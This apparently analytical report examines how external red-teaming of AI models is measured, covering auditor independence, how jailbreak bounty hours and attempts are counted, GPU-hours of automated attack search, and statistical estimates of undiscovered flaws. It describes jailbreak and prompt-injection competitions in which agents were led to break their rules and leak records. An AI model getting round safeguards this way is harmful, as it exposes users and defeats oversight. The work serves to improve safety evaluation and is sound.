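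Brundage and colleagues think that an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for another contract from the same client. They want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that do not involve the audited company directly, and they called for progress by the end of 2026. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. The proposed compromise lets such people do narrow technical work on an audit if they disclose their holdings.

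In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developers, and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They also want each company to use several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ.

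Publishing disagreements would help readers a great deal. If two competent teams examine the same evidence and one calls the safeguards strong while the other calls them untested, the evidence is probably weaker than either verdict alone would suggest. Brundage and colleagues propose studying how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until somebody does that study, a judge's verdict, like the weights in Cumulative Red-Team Hours, may be sensible, but nobody knows how far off it could be.

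The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A lenient auditor could be worse than none, because its certificate might reassure customers and regulators who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

### Long reports and short forms

Critics of the full record say that it takes too much time, that readers can't compare one record with another, and that developers can easily fill it with empty prose. Each complaint has some force. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes time from auditors who often have little of it, especially in small organisations. A team with five days of access might have to spend one of them writing instead of testing. And a developer could fill a page headed "Limitations" with remarks like "no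 test can anticipate every risk", which are true of every test.

Stricter rules don't automatically solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that rigid standards encourage box-ticking and that loose ones let companies shop around for an agreeable auditor.

Supporters can reply that a record does not have to be long. STREAM reports that many of its criteria need only a few sentences, and it includes a three-page template. It also tries to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. Instead of asking how a developer created a test, for example, a form can ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independent checked the answers. After five people tried out a late draft of STREAM on two real reports, its wording was clarified to make the scores more consistent. If attack details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show them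 to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement instead.

For red-teaming, a handful of mandatory fields would already allow useful comparisons. Here are two invented tests that a system card might both summarise as "400 hours, no universal jailbreak":

| Field | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 40 members of the public | 4 specialists who had broken earlier models |
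| Tester-hours | 400, estimated afterwards | 400, logged daily |
| Testing window | 5 business days | 20 business days |
| Version | Checkpoint with older safeguards | Released version |
| Access | Black-box | Grey-box, with classifier scores |
| Failure sought | Any forbidden answer | Universal jailbreak |
| Reason for stopping | Prize period ended | Contract ended |

Test B was almost certainly deeper for universal jailbreaks, and a reader can see this in under a minute without a formula or an auditor. The organisers of either test could fill in the seven-line form from information they should already have.

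The comparison is easy because Test B is at least as good on every line that affects depth. If the specialists had worked on the old checkpoint and the public had attacked the released version, the fields would still show how the tests differed, but readers could no longer tell from them which test deserved more trust. That would depend on how much the safeguards had changed between the two versions, which an auditor who had seen both could judge.

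## What a reported hour contains

In the last comparison, the organisers of Test A estimated its 400 hours afterwards, while the specialists in Test B logged theirs daily. The method of counting can change the total severalfold. One example comes from the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's claim that an external bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

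Nothing in the system card suggests that anyone timed those hours. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts in the public contest by 5 June, four days before the release. It believes this "corresponds to on the order of 1,000 hours of effort" but does not explain how it converted attempts to hours. "On the order of 1,000" could mean several hundred hours or a few thousand, while "over 1,000" sounds like a measured minimum.

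The public contestants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. Both models had the same classifier, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe (a small detector that reads a model's internal activity) for Opus 4.8, so their safeguards were not identical.

### Thirty-six seconds per attempt

A thousand hours is 3.6 million seconds, so the estimate works out to 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, which is very little time for these tasks. Contestants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where they could write the system prompt, connect other tools and send several prompts in one run. Some tasks took only a few actions, but others needed long interactions. When Anthropic ran a separate test of hacking ability in which nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs after an average of 27 turns, more than most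 people could get through in 36 seconds.

There are several possible explanations. Most attempts may have ended at the first prompt, or contestants may have run several at once. Anthropic may also have counted each prompt as an attempt, in which case there were far fewer than 100,000 complete conversations. Or the estimate of 1,000 hours may be wrong. The total would be about 280 hours if the average attempt took 10 seconds, and about 3,300 hours if it took two minutes.

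The private contest was the only part of the bounty that targeted Fable 5 itself. At the same rate of 36 seconds each, its 2,000 submissions would have taken 20 hours. The true figure could be much higher, because verified participants may have worked more slowly and carefully. Anthropic says that the verification requirements and the programme's short duration limited the number of attempts. Still, a reader who sees only the total of "over 1,000 hours" is unlikely to realise that testing of the released model might account for about 20 of them.

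### Hours from usage logs

Anthropic has explained its method more fully for earlier tests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a bug bounty on a prototype of the company's classifiers. They divided time into "buckets" of equal length and treated a tester as active in any bucket in which that person sent at least one query. The estimate for each tester is then:

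hours = number of active buckets × length of a bucket

The result depends heavily on the length of the bucket. Take a tester who sends queries at 10:00, 10:02, 10:40 and 14:00:

| Bucket length | Active buckets | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 2 hours |

The logs alone can't show which answer is right. Fifteen minutes is far too low if the tester spent the gap between 10:02 and 10:40 thinking about the next attack, but it may be about right if the tester was having breakfast.

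Sharma and colleagues therefore asked testers during the programme how long they had worked, and 69 answered. They paid each respondent $50 and made clear that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. They then chose the bucket length that brought the logged total closest to the reported one. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours for the whole programme, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is cautious because it comes from the bottom of that range.

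The researchers also tested the range by fitting the bucket length to some of the respondents and predicting the total hours of the others. To contain that total 90% of the time, the interval had to cover about 99.9% of their simulated results. An ordinary error bar would have made the estimate look much more precise than it was. Even the wider interval assumes that people reported their hours accurately, and Sharma and colleagues warn that testers may have overstated them.

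A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same general method, with five-minute buckets, for a newer set of classifiers. It estimated 1,736 hours over about 198,000 attempts, or just under 32 seconds per attempt. The total corresponds to about 20,800 active buckets, with an average of between nine and ten queries in each. Longer buckets would have produced more hours from the same logs, and so more seconds per attempt, which is why the 32-second figure doesn't show how long a typical attempt took.

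An "attempt" in this test was also a single query, since the paper reports one serious vulnerability as 0.005 per thousand queries, or one in 198,000. A tester who sent 50 messages during one attack would have made 50 attempts by this count, but only one if an attempt meant a whole conversation.

In the same paper, participants also reported how long they had spent developing each successful attack. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours by the tester's own account. Those 30 hours can't be treated as a share of the 1,736 hours, because they might appear in the logs as only ten if much of the work took place away from the model.

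In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers for a week. Its web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours, which works out to about 44 seconds per interaction.

| Test | Hours | Attempts | Seconds per attempt | Source of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty, reported in January 2025 | 4,720 (3,242–7,417) | No total given | Unknown | Logs, with buckets fitted to a survey |
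| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 chat interactions | About 44 | Not stated |
| Newer classifiers, reported in January 2026 | 1,736 | About 198,000 queries | About 32 | Logs, with five-minute buckets |
| Fable 5 public contest, June 2026 | On the order of 1,000 | About 100,000 | 36 | Not stated |

The Fable 5 estimate may have been based on one of these earlier rates. At the January 2026 rate, 100,000 attempts would take about 880 hours, and at the rate of the public demonstration, about 1,230, both of which round to 1,000. If Anthropic did use an earlier rate, it assumed that people attack long programming tasks about as fast as they ask questions about chemistry or biology, which seems doubtful.

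The hours in the table are also a poor basis for ranking these tests. The prototype bounty appears to have involved nearly three times as much work as the test of the newer classifiers, but some of that difference could come from the bucket length. To compare them fairly, Anthropic would need to apply the same calculation to both sets of logs.

### Who counts as a participant

Headcounts have similar problems. About 800 people applied for the prototype bounty, Anthropic invited 405, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Using the mean estimate of total hours, active participants worked an average of about 26 hours each. Dividing the same total by everyone invited would give less than 12 hours each, which could lead readers to underestimate how much the active participants worked.

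Sharma and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all three numbers and their definition of an active tester. Under that definition, though, a tester so skilful that the classifiers blocked only two of their queries would not count as active. That probably made no difference in the prototype bounty, where no participant found a universal jailbreak, but it could matter in a test of weaker safeguards.

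Cunningham and colleagues used a similar filter when they counted queries. They included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants might have joined the bounty to use the model for other purposes. But the filter could also remove careful attackers who rarely set off the classifiers, and a developer should especially want to know about their work.

Anthropic reported 339 participants in its public demonstration. That is also the number of people who got past the first of the eight questions, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed. If the 3,700 hours include those people's time, the average of about 11 hours per participant is too high.

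The card for Fable 5 gives no headcount for either contest. Gray Swan, which hosts both, advertises a community of more than 23,000 people in *Test Safety at Scale*. They can't all have made a serious attempt to attack the safeguards, since 1,000 hours split among 23,000 people is less than three minutes each. A system card should report how many people took part in a test, because the number of registered users only indicates how many could have been invited.

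### Contractors on the same safeguards

Anthropic hired 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5's safeguards. 10a Labs reported spending about 20 hours on one ransomware task, and Trajectory Labs reported two efforts of about five days each. Anthropic does not say how many people worked on these tests. Trajectory Labs' ten days would come to 80 tester-hours if one person worked eight hours a day, or 240 if three people did.

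Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the estimate for the public contest, but Trajectory Labs achieved more. The contestants found only two task-specific jailbreaks, whereas Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox web browser and found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks. UK AISI needed only a few hours to get its first answers to forbidden questions.

An hour from these specialists was probably worth more than an hour from the average contestant, though skill is only part of the reason. Trajectory Labs was adapting an attack it already had. The contestants also had no API access, which limited how much they could automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its caveats.

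The second restriction can use up much of an hour. If a task has ten 30-second steps and the classifier blocks the ninth, a tester who can rewind needs 30 seconds to try a different ninth step. A tester who can't must first repeat the previous eight, so each new idea takes four and a half minutes. In an hour, the first tester could try 120 ideas and the second only 13. A criminal with API access might not face this restriction.

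Evidence from an earlier system also suggests that bounty hours are a poor substitute for expert hours. Participants in a bounty on this system, one of the intermediate designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested, sent 569,000 queries. At 32 seconds each, that would be about 5,000 hours. No participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the system to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not report how many hours the experts spent, so readers cannot calculate how many bounty hours equal one expert hour.

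### How the press reported the hours

Journalists had trouble keeping these kinds of hours separate. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gave most of the important details, including the estimated hours, the number of attempts and the contractors' results. But it put them under a heading that attributed "a handful of successful jailbreaks" to more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming. Trajectory Labs and UK AISI found most of those jailbreaks, and their time was not part of the 1,000 hours.

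Other outlets changed the claim further. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Anthropic put Fable 5 through over 1,000 hours of external red-teaming and also ran a bug bounty. The article described one exercise as two and attributed the hours to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

Press coverage changed a larger total in a similar way. Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported "thousands of hours in total" of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. Quartz (2026) repeated the figure but left out the internal teams, so all the work appeared to be external. The journalists could have read more carefully, but Anthropic made the mistake easy by publishing a combined total with no breakdown. The statement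 would still be accurate if Anthropic's own staff did 90% of the hours.

### Work that hours include or leave out

Two honest testers with the same skill and access could report very different hours for the same work if one uses usage logs and the other uses timesheets. Timesheet rules vary between firms, so the last column below describes what a typical contractor would probably record.

| Activity | Estimate from usage logs | Contractor's timesheet |
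|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions and earlier results | Mostly left out | Included |
| Building attack tools | Left out, except when testing them on the model | Included if the tools are for this client |
| Waiting for the model to finish | Partly included | Included if the tester stays at work |
| Writing up the findings | Left out | Included |
| Repeating an old attack with small changes | Included | Included |
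| Leaving a script to run overnight | Included, though nobody is working | Left out |
| Registering and never taking part | No hours, but may increase the headcount | Does not arise |

Suppose a specialist spends an hour reading, three hours building a tool, two hours attacking the model, an hour waiting for a long run to finish and an hour writing a report. The timesheet shows eight hours. A log that counts the five-minute periods containing queries might show about two hours, because the tester sent queries only while attacking the model. If a developer added the timesheet total to a log-based total from a bounty, the sum would mix all working time with time spent querying the model.

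Logs can also overstate hours. A script that sends one query every five minutes would register as 24 hours of work a day. To check for automation, Sharma and colleagues removed API queries that arrived much faster than a person could send them by hand, which changed their mean estimate by less than 150 hours. This suggests that automation did not greatly inflate the estimate for the prototype bounty, though the check would miss a slow script. Log-based hours are likely to become less reliable as more testers hand routine work to AI agents.

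Some hours go into work that has little to do with the safeguards. Participants in the prototype bounty submitted 113 reports, nine of which were attacks on the wrong subject. Sharma and colleagues found that in the most serious reports, participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading instead of defeating the classifiers. This was sensible, since the grader decided who got paid. But the total includes the time they spent on the grader, and a reader would assume that all the hours went into testing the safeguards.

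How much testers can do in an hour also depends on the feedback they get. OpenAI gave the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 special access that showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI says this helped them probe likely weak points more systematically than ordinary access would have allowed. Testers who can immediately see which safeguard blocked an attempt can spend the rest of the hour on that safeguard instead of guessing what caused the refusal.

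### Eighty GPU-years

Automated testing makes the problem of units worse, because a GPU-hour measures how long a chip ran and not how much testing it did. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take a single A100 chip about 80 years, but a cluster of 1,000 such chips would finish in 29 days. The figure can't be compared with the 5,000 human hours for GPT-5, so it doesn't show that OpenAI increased its testing 140-fold.

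To turn GPU-hours into attempts, a reader would need to know which model carried out the attacks and how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it used for each one. A simple version of the calculation is:

attempts = GPU-hours × tokens per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per attempt

The following numbers are invented, but both cases are plausible:

| | Small attacking model, short attempts | Large attacking model, long attempts |
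|---|---|---|
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Attempts in 700,000 GPU-hours | 1.75 billion | 140,000 |

One answer is 12,500 times as large as the other. Both also assume that all the computing went into making attempts. OpenAI's search included reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes and failures, so some of the computing may have gone into training the attacker. In the card, OpenAI does not name the attacking models or give the number of tokens or attempts.

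Readers also need to know what counted as success. A search that stops at the first forbidden answer is much easier than one that must find a method that works on hundreds of tasks. OpenAI reports this, which is much more useful than the GPU-hours. It tested the best universal jailbreak from its search on CyberGym, a set of tasks that require a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to zero after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

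The fall to zero is good news about one attack that OpenAI already knew of. It doesn't indicate how much computing a new search would need to find another. OpenAI could measure that by running the same search again on the repaired system and reporting the GPU-hours before the first success, a machine version of time to break.

Converting GPU-hours into tester-hours is harder still. A human team and an automated attacker would have to attack the same safeguards until each caused the same kind of failure. If the humans needed 50 tester-hours and the automated attacker needed 10,000 GPU-hours, one tester-hour would equal 200 GPU-hours, and OpenAI's search would equal 3,500 tester-hours. But this rate would apply only to that attacker, that system and that kind of flaw. GPU-hours would count for nothing against a flaw the attacker could never find. The rate would also go out of date as automated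 attackers improved.

Anthropic describes its own automated testing of Fable 5 without GPU-hours. The attacker was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. It could take up to 400 turns on each short cyber task and, unlike the human contestants, could go back or start again after a block. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. Readers would still want to know how many times the agent tried each task, but this description is more informative than a figure of 80 GPU-years.

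Neither company's automated work counts as external red-teaming, however large it is, because the developer chooses the attacking model, sets its goals, decides when to stop and selects the results to publish. If the developer's staff have overlooked a kind of attack, they may well build an attacking model that doesn't try it. The developer may also test its safeguards against attacks similar to those it trained them on. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If the agent in the published test produced similar attacks, its 5% success rate may be lower than an outsider's agent would achieve.

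Internal automation is still valuable. OpenAI's search found a serious weakness before the release, and the company repaired it. Outsiders can also use automation, as the four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 did alongside their manual work. Such testing is external, and the report should list human hours and automated work separately.

### A tester-hour that an auditor can check

A loose definition of a tester-hour, which allows for both logged and estimated time, is enough for discussing published figures, but an auditor would need something stricter:

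**A tester-hour is 60 minutes in which one identifiable person prepared, carried out or analysed attempts to make a stated version of a model or its safeguards fail, and which that person recorded on the same day.**

Several rules would settle the doubtful cases:

- Two people who work together for an hour produce two tester-hours. The record gives each person's employer, so that nobody can mix the developer's staff with outsiders.
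- Preparation and attack time appear separately. Building a tool for this test counts as preparation. Building it for an earlier test does not count, but the record mentions that the testers reused it.
- Waiting counts only while the tester is watching the run or doing other work on the test. Unattended machine time goes in a separate entry, with the attacking model, the tokens, the number of attempts and the test for success.
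- Applying to take part, general training and writing the final report do not count.
- Repeated attacks count, but the record marks them as repeats, so that a reader can discount them.
- Hours on a stand-in model appear under the name of that model.

An auditor could then compare the testers' records with the usage logs for a random sample of days. Six hours of attack time on a day with no queries would need an explanation, while six hours of preparation might not. The auditor would not have to read every conversation, and the working attacks could stay confidential.

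Most hobbyists in a public contest won't fill in timesheets, so the developer could publish an estimate of their hours instead, as long as it labels the figure as an estimate and gives the method, the bucket length and a range. Sharma and colleagues' survey for this purpose cost almost $3,000, in a programme that paid out $95,000 in total, so cost is a weak reason to omit the estimate.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to report the Fable 5 bounty's "over 1,000 hours" as two numbers: an estimate of roughly 1,000 tester-hours on Claude Opus 4.8, with a range, and a possibly much smaller number for Fable 5.

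## How findings grow with more testers and more time

The hundredth hour of a test will usually turn up less than the first, even if an auditor has checked every tester-hour. Ecologists who count species and engineers who test software have long dealt with the same pattern, and they use what a search has found to estimate what it has missed. Their methods could work for red-teaming too, but they need records that developers rarely publish, and testers often work in ways that break the methods' assumptions.

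### The discovery curve

Suppose testers come across flaw *i* at an average rate of *rᵢ* times per tester-hour. If that rate stays constant, the chance that they have still missed the flaw after *t* hours is e^(−rᵢt), so the chance that they have found it is 1 − e^(−rᵢt). Adding up these chances for all the flaws gives the number that testers can expect to find:

expected finds by time t = Σ (1 − e^(−rᵢt))

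Each term in the sum is the depth of the test for one flaw. For example, an imaginary model might have 30 flaws, of which ten are easy to find, ten are medium and ten are hard. On average, testers come across each easy flaw once every 5 hours, each medium flaw once every 50 hours, and each hard flaw once every 500 hours.

| Tester-hours | Easy flaws found | Medium flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total |
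|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | About 11 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 1.8 | About 20 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.6 | About 29 |

Testers make about 11 findings in the first 10 hours and only 18 more in the next 990. After 100 hours they have almost certainly found every easy flaw, but there is still an 82% chance that they have missed any given hard one. If the hard flaws are the dangerous ones, a long list of findings gives little assurance that the model is safe.

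In this example, each tenfold increase in hours adds only eight to ten finds. Research on fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it many generated inputs, has found similar patterns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code a fuzzer reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a rule, proposed by Marcel Böhme and colleagues, that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

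A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has few flaws left, because the testers may have run out of ideas. A flaw they would never think to look for has a discovery rate of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum however long they work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the related point that harm rates depend on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. Discovery rates also depend on more than the model, and a different team would have different ones.

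Speed and creativity therefore affect the curve differently. Testers who work twice as fast double every rate, which has the same effect as doubling the hours. More creative testers raise some rates above zero. In the mathematical model of vulnerability discovery in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), more creative approaches uncover more vulnerabilities even when they are slower.

### The chance that the next finding is new

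Nobody knows the rates in advance, so a developer can't calculate the curve for a real model. It can, however, estimate how likely the next valid report is to describe a new flaw. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It needs only two counts:

chance that the next finding is new ≈ flaws reported exactly once ÷ all valid reports

Suppose a bug bounty receives 200 valid reports describing 60 different flaws. Of these, 24 appear in one report, 16 appear in two, and 20 appear in three or more. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 12% of further reports (24 ÷ 200) should describe a new flaw.

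This works because a report's flaw would have been new to someone who had read the other 199 only if no other report described it. That is true of 24 of the 200 reports, so the chance that the next report describes a new flaw should be about 24 in 200, or 12%.

The calculation has to include duplicates. If the developer keeps only one entry per flaw, all 60 flaws appear once, and the estimate rises from 12% to 100%.

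The best evidence for the method in testing comes from *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for species. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and what the input makes the program do, such as follow a particular path through the code, corresponds to the animal's species. Böhme hypothesized that the rare species in a sample provide information about the species still missing from it. To check this, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the fuzzer produced more inputs.

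They held up even though the fuzzer built on inputs that had already uncovered something new, so its inputs were not independent draws. This is encouraging, because human red-teamers also build on whatever has just worked. But a red team may finish with 20 findings, while fuzzers produce enormous samples. Böhme mentions that Google's fuzzing service was generating around 10 trillion inputs a day.

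The estimate is much less reliable when the sample is small. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using it to decide when software is ready for release, and call it a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the average true chance of 27.7%. But it was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulated tests, compared with 89% when there were 100 reports. With 25 reports, a developer that treated the estimate as a guaranteed maximum would therefore have been wrong almost half the time.

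The meaning of the estimate also depends on who sent the reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want reports from ordinary users, so that the result describes what the next user will experience. If the reports come from red-teamers, 12% is the chance that the next report from similar red-teamers will be new. A criminal group with other skills might find something new far more often. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the missing 12% could include the only serious flaw.

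The same counts give a rough minimum for the number of flaws that testers have missed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to machine-learning systems, also highlights this lower bound, which comes from the statistician Anne Chao. It equals the square of the number of flaws reported once, divided by twice the number reported twice. In the bounty example this gives 24² ÷ (2 × 16) = 18, so the model probably has at least 78 flaws rather than just the 60 reported. The missed flaws would together make up only about an eighth of future reports, because each is hard to find.

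### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without draining it. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Software engineers have borrowed this method, capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a program from the overlap between inspectors. Two red teams can do the same:

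total flaws ≈ (Team A's flaws × Team B's flaws) ÷ flaws that both found

Suppose Team A found 12 flaws and Team B found 10, with 4 in common. Team B found 4 of Team A's 12 flaws, or one third. If Team B also found about a third of all flaws, its 10 would imply a total of about 30. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 would remain undiscovered.

With numbers this small, changing the overlap by one flaw changes the estimate a lot. An overlap of three would give a total of 40, and an overlap of five would give 24. Chapman's correction for small counts adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 27.6 instead of 30. An approximate 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from the 18 flaws already known to about 41. The estimate is still useful because it suggests that the teams have missed quite a lot, but it is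 too imprecise to report as "12 flaws remaining".

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets six conditions for using capture–recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' behaviour. For two red teams, these four matter most:

- Both teams attack the same version of the model, and the developer repairs nothing in between.
- Neither team knows the other's methods or findings.
- Each team is equally likely to find any of the flaws.
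- Someone can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.

Red-teamers often break the second condition without meaning to. If both teams start from the same public collection of jailbreaks, they will find many of the same flaws. If this raises their overlap from four to eight, the estimate falls to 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The teams now know of 14 flaws between them, so only one seems to be missing, even though the model is no safer.

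The third condition almost never holds, and violating it has a similar effect even when the teams have never met. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of a model's 10 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of its 20 hard ones. Each team will find about 11 flaws, and about 8.3 of them will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 11 × 11 ÷ 8.3, or about 15, half the true number of 30.

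The estimate can also be too high. If the developer assigns one team to biology and the other to cyberattacks, the teams may find only one flaw in common, and the formula gives 120. If the developer fixes all the flaws Team A found before Team B begins, the teams will have no findings in common, and the formula gives no answer. But when two teams have had the same task and the same version, shared methods and uneven difficulty are more likely problems, so a cautious reader should treat the estimate as a minimum.

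Testers who share what they learn may find more than teams kept apart. In experiments with fuzzers, *UltraFuzz* reports that well-coordinated machines sped up by more than their number would explain, which may contradict the rule that Böhme and colleagues proposed. A sensible compromise for red-teaming would be to have two teams work separately at first, compare their lists of findings, and then share methods for the rest of the test. The developer would get an estimate from the first stage and probably more findings from the second.

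### One tester for 100 hours, or twenty for five

The discovery curve treats all tester-hours as interchangeable, but a developer can buy 100 hours from a few testers or from many. For example, only one tester in 20 might be able to find a particular flaw, perhaps because it takes an unusual combination of knowledge, and those who can find it might need five hours on average.

One tester with 100 hours will almost certainly find the flaw if he or she is the right kind of person, but the chance of that is only 5%. With twenty testers who work five hours each, every tester has a 5% chance of being the right kind of person, and then a 63% chance of finding the flaw in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

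1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − e⁻¹))²⁰ ≈ 47%

If a flaw takes 20 hours of preparation, such as learning how the safeguards react and building a tool to exploit it, and any competent tester will succeed after that, the lone tester finds it with 100 hours available. The twenty testers never find it because each of them stops after five hours.

| How the 100 hours are divided | Flaw that 1 tester in 20 can see | Flaw that takes 20 hours of preparation |
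|---|---|---|
| 1 tester for 100 hours | 5% | Found |
| 4 testers for 25 hours each | 18% | Found |
| 20 testers for 5 hours each | 47% | Never found |

All three tests would appear in a system card as "100 hours of external red-teaming". Four testers may be the best choice for a developer that doesn't know which kind of flaw its model has, although they would have only an 18% chance of finding the first kind.

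More hours from the same testers help little with the first flaw. If each of the twenty testers worked 100 hours instead of five, the total would rise to 2,000 hours, but the chance of finding the flaw would rise only from 47% to 64%, because there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty can see it. Forty testers working five hours each would have a 72% chance of finding it in a total of 200 hours.

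The twenty testers could find the second flaw if they worked in turn, each starting from the previous tester's notes and tools. A contracted team can do this routinely, but few public competitions would encourage it because contestants are rivals for the prizes.

### Returns to extra people in bug bounties

The best data on adding testers come from ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. It found that the number of bugs found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers therefore found about 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many.

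It would be unsafe to conclude from this figure that extra researchers bring no diminishing returns, or that doubling the testers on an AI model would double the findings. The figure comes from comparing different programmes, not from adding people to the same one. A company with a popular website and a lot of code is likely to attract more researchers and also to have more bugs for them to find. In the same data, programmes with more popular websites did receive more reports.

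The diminishing returns from time were clearer. A programme's weekly discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after launch, so the tenth week produced about 40% as many as the first, and the hundredth about 16%. On that curve, doubling a programme's length yields about 50% more bugs in total. Some programmes didn't follow this curve. Twitter's weekly discoveries stayed almost constant, and discoveries at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

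Part of this decline probably comes from researchers spending less time searching, rather than from bugs becoming scarce. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened, apparently because researchers moved to the new targets. They had no data on how long anyone worked, so they couldn't tell how much of the decline came from less searching and how much from bugs being harder to find. A developer that logged tester-hours could separate the two.

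Individual researchers also ran out of bugs to find. According to the fitted curves, a researcher's tenth bug in the same programme was about 70 times rarer than the first, but across all of that researcher's programmes it was only about 11 times rarer. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person brings a particular set of skills, finds what those skills can reveal in one target, and can then use them again on another. They therefore advise companies to recruit new researchers rather than try harder to keep those who have already done well. This advice suits the flaw that only one tester in 20 can see. It applies less clearly to flaws that need long preparation, because a researcher who is paid per bug has little reason to spend 20 hours on a single uncertain one.

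### What large AI competitions have found

Anthropic's 2022 crowd study and the 2023 DEF CON event are dated because both involved much older models. Newer competitions target AI agents and are considerably larger or better documented. Gray Swan hosted all three competitions in the table below.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 22 models, 44 scenarios |
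| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported in March 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Bounty reported with Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 0.19% to 14.29% of attempts, depending on the model | 11 scenarios |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first of these, which lasted a month and had a prize pool of $171,800. Contestants tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

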